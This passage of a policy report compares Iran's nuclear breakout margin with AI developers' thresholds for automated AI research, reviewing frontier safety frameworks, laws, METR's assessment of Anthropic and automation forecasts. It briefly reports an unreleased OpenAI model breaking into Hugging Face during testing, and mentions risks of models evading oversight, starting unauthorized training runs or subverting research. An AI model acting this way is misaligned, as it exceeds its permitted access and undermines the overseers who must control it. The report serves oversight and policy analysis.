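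The same report describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is believed to keep much of this uranium. The complex also contains the plant that Iran declared just before the 2025 bombing. Reuters reports that inspectors have still never seen the plant, and Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that they were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. The association presumes that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium towards the plant. If so, inspectors at the site would have noticed this kind of activity quickly under the 2015 deal.

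Iran blames the attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under military threat, but also promised to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply, in a joint statement quoted by Murphy, that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Both statements can be true, because inspections depend on the state's consent, and a state that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide where its uranium is.

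Diplomacy has not produced a final agreement. In June 2026 Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) described a possible framework in which Iran would halt enrichment for 15 to 20 years, dismantle its nuclear facilities and let inspectors oversee the disposal of its material. The memorandum the two countries signed later that month had weaker terms on uranium. According to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), US officials said the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, in return for a waiver of sanctions rather than a permanent end to them. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest, and the deadline passed on August 17 without a deal.

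In November Iran sent Washington a new nuclear proposal through Qatar. A senior Iranian official said Iran would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands, but gave no details of the proposal, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). A week later Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President JD Vance, who had been involved in the negotiations, to domestic work. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on December 5 that talks were still possible on the basis of the June memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Two days later ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the talks were stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes.

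Even a strict new deal might not restore the old breakout time. *Coming Up Short* uses a deliberately crude model to estimate that breakout would take perhaps six to seven months if a deal left Iran with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium. Under the 2015 deal it was about a year, and the time is shorter now because Iran has better centrifuges and can install them faster. The estimate assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in reserve, which is uncertain after two wars.

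Once a deal has removed all of Iran's uranium, the warning margin can grow further only through faster detection and response or slower rebuilding. The essay suggests destroying any centrifuges in storage and restoring verification of that part of the program. Neither measure was in the terms that had leaked when the essay was published.

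## Where do safety frameworks and laws now draw the line on automated AI research?

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model's capabilities or the speed of AI progress passes a set threshold. They have no equivalent of the one-year target in the Iran deal.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon listed automated AI research among the risks they track. The other six, including Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, did not.

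The table shows the thresholds of the three best-known developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025, but OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026.

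| Level | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | Stronger safeguards, and outside review of the company's risk report |
| OpenAI: High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
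| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
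| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same, with a higher level of security |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Ability, pace and share of the work

Anthropic's pace test is the most carefully defined of these thresholds. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain, because the gains multiply. Doubling researchers' productivity might not meet the test, because twice the research effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

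The new pace has to be double the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, also has to be a plausible and substantial cause of the change. The trend has to seem likely to accelerate progress further.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, AI could make research dramatically faster than people could manage alone without crossing the threshold, if something else slowed research by as much. For example, new ideas might get harder to find, leaving overall progress at its old pace. Anthropic excluded this case because a steady trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable if the only worry is runaway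 speed, but a company in this position could have handed most of its research over to AI systems, and a test based on pace would not detect it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold, so two people could look at the same progress data and disagree about whether the company had reached it. It also applies only once a model has sped up AI development, whereas the automation level applies as soon as a model can do the work, even if Google has not let it do so.

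OpenAI describes its Critical level as recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research. It calls the superhuman agent a "leading indicator" and the fivefold speed-up a "lagging" one. The speed-up is an imperfect sign of full automation. A lab might move five times faster while people still choose the research, or it might automate all its research but progress more slowly because it has too few chips.

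None of the three companies directly measures how much of the research AI does. OpenAI's High level describes very useful help for human researchers, which is partial automation. The ability tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are met only by a model that could replace the researchers, which is close to full automation. Substantial automation lies between these two levels. A test of the pace of progress might detect it, but only if progress also sped up enough.

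In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold nearer this gap, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but the current version of its framework has only the threshold in the table. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

### Who decides, and what follows

Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approve the regular risk reports, which cover whether the company has crossed any of its thresholds. If a report's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

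Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds the latest version of the framework better overall but calls its governance section thin and says the framework relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

Anthropic has made the firmest promise of outside review. If a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. But this requirement applies only once Anthropic has concluded that a model is past the threshold, so it is a weak check if Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model is not. The trust can request a review at any time, which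 partly fixes this.

The consequences of crossing a threshold differ more than the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's Critical level is the only one that calls for a halt in all circumstances. Anthropic had a similar policy until February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive explained that Anthropic dropped the policy because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

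Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Otherwise it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic has therefore made no commitment to stop in a close race where some developers are careless, which is probably the most dangerous case.

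Once a model passes either level, Google DeepMind requires adequate security before development continues. It requires a safety case only before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use. Using the model to run large parts of AI research would presumably count as high-risk, but the framework does not define the term.

OpenAI has not announced that any model is Critical for self-improvement, but it has tested the same rule on cybersecurity, where the Critical level also calls for a halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, partly because of preliminary evidence about Astra in August 2026, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training continued. By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed in *Path to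 Astra* that the model was Critical for cybersecurity and had set out stronger safeguards for its release.

The halt was therefore partial and short. The framework allows this because a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. A halt over self-improvement could end just as quickly.

### OpenAI's Critical level and its critics

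The most detailed criticism of any of these thresholds is a forum post from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. It argues that the Critical level comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether it has been reached.

The objection about lateness applies mainly to the fivefold speed-up. If "several months" means six, the post estimates that OpenAI could make about three years' worth of progress before it had to stop. Six months at five times the 2024 pace is two and a half years' worth, and progress made while the pace was building up would add to that, so three is a fair estimate. The post adds that a superhuman research agent would be no better as a warning, because the model would already be better at AI research than the best people.

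The post contrasts this with Anthropic's factor of two, which is much stricter but has milder consequences when crossed. A company that has to halt at a threshold has more reason to set it high.

The objection about measurement is harder to answer. OpenAI gives one example of a generational improvement, the step from its o1 model to o3, but doesn't define the term, say how to compare releases, or specify how many months "several" is. According to the post, even for the best-measured trend, the efficiency of the algorithms used in early training, the high estimate is about three times the low one. Researchers measure the later stages of training, which have produced many recent gains, even less precisely. A fivefold acceleration would probably be obvious to people inside the company, but it would be much harder to prove it to anyone else or to prove that it had lasted long enough.

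The post notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 that no outside organization had evaluated. Outsiders had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. The post also criticizes a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for doing so, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them. These include not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm and remaining more protective than the competitor.

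The post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's "time horizon" has passed two months. The time horizon, a measure developed by METR, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The post bases the two-month figure on roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference, and describes it as somewhat arbitrary. This threshold would be much easier to test than a fivefold speed-up, though evaluators would need many tasks that take people months.

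Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because of Astra's cyber capabilities and because an unreleased model, during testing, had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's August announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention the self-improvement levels. The April 2025 definitions of those levels still appear to be the latest published.

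The new rules may make that wording matter less. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI would then have to justify such a run whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

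At the end of that month OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes OpenAI's two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" on this gap and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. He thinks this amounts to "saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh on the demand for safeguards, but the strictness of an evolving limit does depend on who revises it.

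### Laws and outside proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no threshold for automated research and leaves developers to choose their own thresholds. As METR quotes it, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that covers how it defines thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The law also covers internal use, where automated research would happen. Developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks.

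SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, so the law could in principle make a voluntary threshold binding. But Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to the legal requirements of California and the European Union, so it is unclear whether California could enforce OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level.

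New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California, New York relies on developers' own frameworks and sets no threshold for automated research.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is slightly more demanding about thresholds. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that the current model has not reached. The code doesn't specify how far beyond the current model that level must be.

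The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

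A ban like that would need a legal definition that separates recursive self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to build AI, which every leading developer now practices. Jackson addresses this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and also asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. Drawing the line by configuration has an advantage over testing only the model, because the same model could be a coding assistant at one company and run the whole research cycle at another.

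*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards at two thresholds. Once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power (for instance, by starting unauthorized training runs), and quickly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge. Once AI could rapidly and autonomously improve to catastrophic capabilities, developers should also have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing their most important software.

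### Do any of these thresholds refer to time remaining?

None of these developers or laws defines a threshold as an amount of time left before a danger, though several thresholds involve time in some other way. Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up measure pace, which gives the time remaining only if the distance is also known. A developer moving at twice its old speed could be a month or ten years from a catastrophic capability. The two-month time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a model could pass it long before or shortly after becoming dangerous.

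The proposal by Clymer and colleagues comes closer, because its threshold for stronger security depends on whether a *rapid* move to catastrophic capabilities has become possible, which is much like asking whether breakout time has become short.

Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a warning margin. For each critical level it sets an "alert threshold", which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the company next assesses it. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold to keep what it calls its "safety buffer". Heinonen's proposal for Iran had a similar aim. But Google DeepMind doesn't publish the length of its buffer. The buffer only has to last until the next assessment, and it doesn't explicitly include time to build the safeguards.

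OpenAI's High level also serves as an early warning. OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches High, so that all three are ready when a model becomes Critical. It does not estimate how long the move from High to Critical would take. Two years would probably be ample warning, but if the move took three months, most of the work would have to be finished before a model reached High.

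Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, not measured in time, between a model and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The only remaining buffer is the word "expect" in the pace test, which lets the company act on a forecast of doubled progress instead of waiting to observe it.

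Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These deadlines don't change with the pace of research, so faster research means more progress between reports.

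## How far has AI research been automated, and how well is that known?

Breakout estimates for Iran started from a count of its uranium and centrifuges. An estimate of the time left before substantial automation must similarly start from how much of the research AI systems already do and how much they have sped it up. Most of the public information on both comes from AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, but notes that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's account of its own research acceleration is also self-reported.

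### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

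METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that software can grade. Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

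Unreleased models made a large difference to this result. METR dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says these models make it untenable to argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. The public models alone could support that argument. Outsiders who see only public releases might therefore misjudge both the current pace and which model is the most advanced.

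METR also found that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. For now, AI mostly helps people do more. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. By the definitions used here, Anthropic is still at partial automation.

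### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Under other reasonable choices, the estimated acceleration factor ranges from 1.1, which would be barely noticeable, to 2.9, which would mean the speed of progress had nearly tripled. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well.

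The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

A jump and an acceleration may both have happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fit the data quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, but a less alarming one, because a jump doesn't have to repeat.

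METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with this judgment, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. This range matters a lot for a breakout estimate. Even if two analysts agreed on how much progress remained before a dangerous level, one who assumed a pace of 1.3 would expect the wait to be more than twice as long as one who assumed a pace of 3.

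### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

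The best objection to METR's guess, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, a year later. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. When OpenAI introduced them in 2024, progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its pace. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough in 2024.

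Epoch AI's work gives this some support. Epoch tested whether four measures of AI capability had accelerated and found strong evidence that three had. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models.

METR agrees with nostalgebraist that something other than AI assistance contributed a lot at the start, but they differ over what has kept the pace up since then. If the cause is a new training method, Anthropic may continue at its new pace without getting any faster. If it is AI assistance, better models could speed up research further, and a breakout estimate based on today's pace would be too long. The published benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right, because both predict about the same trend so far. METR's reasons for favoring AI assistance are largely secret.

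### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where a conclusion depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

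Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for estimating the time remaining, but readers have to take it on trust. They can't tell, for instance, whether METR looked at a possible shortage of chips for experiments and found it unimportant, or had too little data to judge.

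Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive. The first reason is a good one even for people who care only about safety, because a description of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help competitors do the same, which would shorten the time remaining for everyone. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and it could use either reason to withhold almost anything interesting.

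METR also did not see everything it had planned to. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these conflicts, and none of this suggests that its conclusions are wrong. But the public evidence for "around twice" is much weaker than the evidence METR saw.

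### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress that could plausibly be caused by automation. Its statements moved closer to that threshold during 2026. In April, Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

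Brinsa writes that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" accurately described Anthropic's estimate, but most readers would not have guessed how close to two it was.

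In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR had been more critical of the evidence in Anthropic's February report. In its review, METR said a staff survey had too few participants and too coarse questions to provide much information about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's more important objection was that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because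 other evidence, including its own tests, suggested the model could not automate research in any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

At the start of November, Anthropic went further and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. A few days later, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argued that Anthropic appeared to have met the threshold already. METR had found that the pace had about doubled and thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, which she took to satisfy both parts of the threshold.

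This is less certain for two reasons. First, Anthropic's test requires double the *fastest* sustained pace from before AI contributed much, but METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been fairly slow for Anthropic. The same recent progress might fall short of double an earlier, faster pace. Second, several of METR's own alternative estimates are well below a factor of two.

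However, the test also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and when Anthropic says it "may imminently" reach the threshold, it is close to saying that it expects to. METR's word, "plausible", probably describes the public evidence better than Cotra's conclusion does. But plausibility should arguably be enough for a warning threshold, since a warning is meant to prompt action before anyone is certain.

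### Why simpler measures mislead

Companies have easier ways to track automation than METR's, but each has serious problems.

**Lines of code.** Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result barely changes with how useful code is as a substitute for other work. If extra code is of little use, researchers will have moved to other tasks, so an eightfold rise means AI has made coding extremely fast and freed a lot of time, whereas if extra code is very useful, they will be coding nearly all day,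 and a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the rise.

But each line of the new code may be worth less than a line of the old. AI systems might use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is longer by an amount near the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Researchers may also be using AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with him.

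Making researchers more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. On one published assumption that Kwa uses, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. Research could therefore be less than twice as fast even with eight times as much code, if productivity rose by less than a factor of 3.5.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, starting from doubled progress and inferring how much help researchers must be getting. Overall progress also depends on the growth of training compute, which has not sped up, so better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' work and computing power matter about equally in finding them, their work must be going four to nine times as fast. She then adjusts for the easiest ideas being found first, and gets roughly ten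 times. Her figure is much higher than Kwa's 3.5 mainly because she starts from a doubling of all progress, while he considers only the research. Anyone who quotes a "speed-up from AI" without saying which of these it measures could be wrong by a factor of five.

**Staff surveys.** Cotra notes that her figure of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. According to Brinsa, staff in October's informal Slack polls estimated an average twelvefold speed-up from the best internal model. METR gave these polls little weight, so the match supports Cotra's figure less than it appears to.

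People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR study, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with AI tools, which can no longer explain much at Anthropic. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their own work, the median answer was that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed can increase more than value when the extra tasks people finish are minor.

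In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold productivity gain from AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, pointed out that it was unclear what this meant. On one simple reading, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work per hour, including in meetings and while thinking, which the post considered very unlikely. A randomized trial would be more reliable than asking people, but METR has found that developers now like AI too much to accept being assigned to work without it.

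**Benchmarks.** Scores on a benchmark stop rising once models can do nearly all its tasks, even if the models are still improving. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. Anthropic said that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. At that rate, even a hard test is useful for only a short time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models from late November, concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

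Current benchmarks also mainly test software engineering, and much less the work of coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue, as Chan and colleagues note. This weakness matters more for breakout estimates because it makes benchmarks least informative about the step to substantial automation, which analysts most need to predict. A model could score nearly 100% on coding and still choose poor experiments, or its judgment could improve a great deal without visibly changing its scores.

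### Indicators that might work better

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 indicators of how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table lists the main indicators and the paper's estimate of how hard each would be for companies to collect.

| Indicator | What it would help to show | Effort for companies |
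|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks, and staff surveys | Whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research | Low |
| Randomized trials comparing people and AI | The same | High |
| Number of researchers, use of computing power, and the share of spending that goes to capital | How far automation has gone | Fairly low |
| How researchers spend their time | How far automation has gone, and its effect on oversight | Moderate |
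| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems are allowed to do | The effect on oversight | Fairly low |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process | The effect on oversight | Moderate |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | The effect on oversight | High |

Records of high-stakes decisions and of how researchers spend their time look most useful for a breakout estimate. If researchers stopped choosing experiments and instead spent their days approving AI systems' choices, a company would be moving from partial to substantial automation, even if its benchmark scores and pace of progress hadn't changed.

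No indicator is reliable alone, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining them. For example, more use of AI in important decisions might be harmless if the AI's work is good, but would be a serious concern if reviewers were also finding more defects in that work. If the number of researchers fell, AI might have replaced them or a competitor might have hired them, and data on computing power and spending would help show which.

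Some of this information is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. They list the use of computing power among the best candidates for such reporting. Companies may not volunteer that information, as Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check on a similar question suggests. Industry totals would protect trade secrets better than company reports, but they could hide a developer far ahead of the rest, the one a breakout estimate would most need to cover.

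Mowshowitz wants Congress to read METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A subpoena would let Congress get the evidence without relying on Anthropic to volunteer it, but the public still couldn't check that evidence if Congress kept it confidential.

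## What estimates exist of the time left before substantial automation?

None of the main published forecasts covers exactly the interval from partial to substantial automation. Most forecasters estimate when AI will be able to replace human researchers entirely, so their forecasts also include the step from substantial to full automation. A few forecast as far as superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

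### The forecasts

Until November 2026, forecasters mostly expected full automation at the end of 2028 or later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives its estimate in its title. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, nearly double its author's earlier estimate. Google DeepMind's latest model had not reached either of DeepMind's thresholds for automated research, and the forecasting company FutureSearch thought DeepMind was unlikely to report even an early-warning level before 2028.

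Then METR reported that Anthropic was probably making progress about twice as fast as before, and within days several forecasters published much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects AI that can replace human researchers in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives this a slightly less than even chance.

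Each estimate in the table starts from the state of AI at its date.

| Source | Estimate | Method and main assumption | Interval covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation in about 2032 | Simulations with a few uncertain parameters, which vary independently | Partial to almost full automation |
| Redwood Research, before METR's November report | A little under 30% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 | Judgment, after AI did unexpectedly well on large software tasks | Partial to full |
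| GovAI, September 2026 | AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028 | The length of task that AI can do keeps doubling about every three months | Roughly partial to substantial |
| FutureSearch, October 2026 | About 31% chance that Google DeepMind reports reaching an alert threshold for automated research before the end of 2027 | Google DeepMind's current results, and expected progress at other companies | Part of the way from partial to full |
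| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027 | Anthropic's internal automation trend continues | Partial to substantial, then to almost full |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | The current acceleration compounds | Partial to beyond full |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace human researchers, probably in 2027; a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | Several models, which take METR's findings as correct | Partial to full, and beyond |
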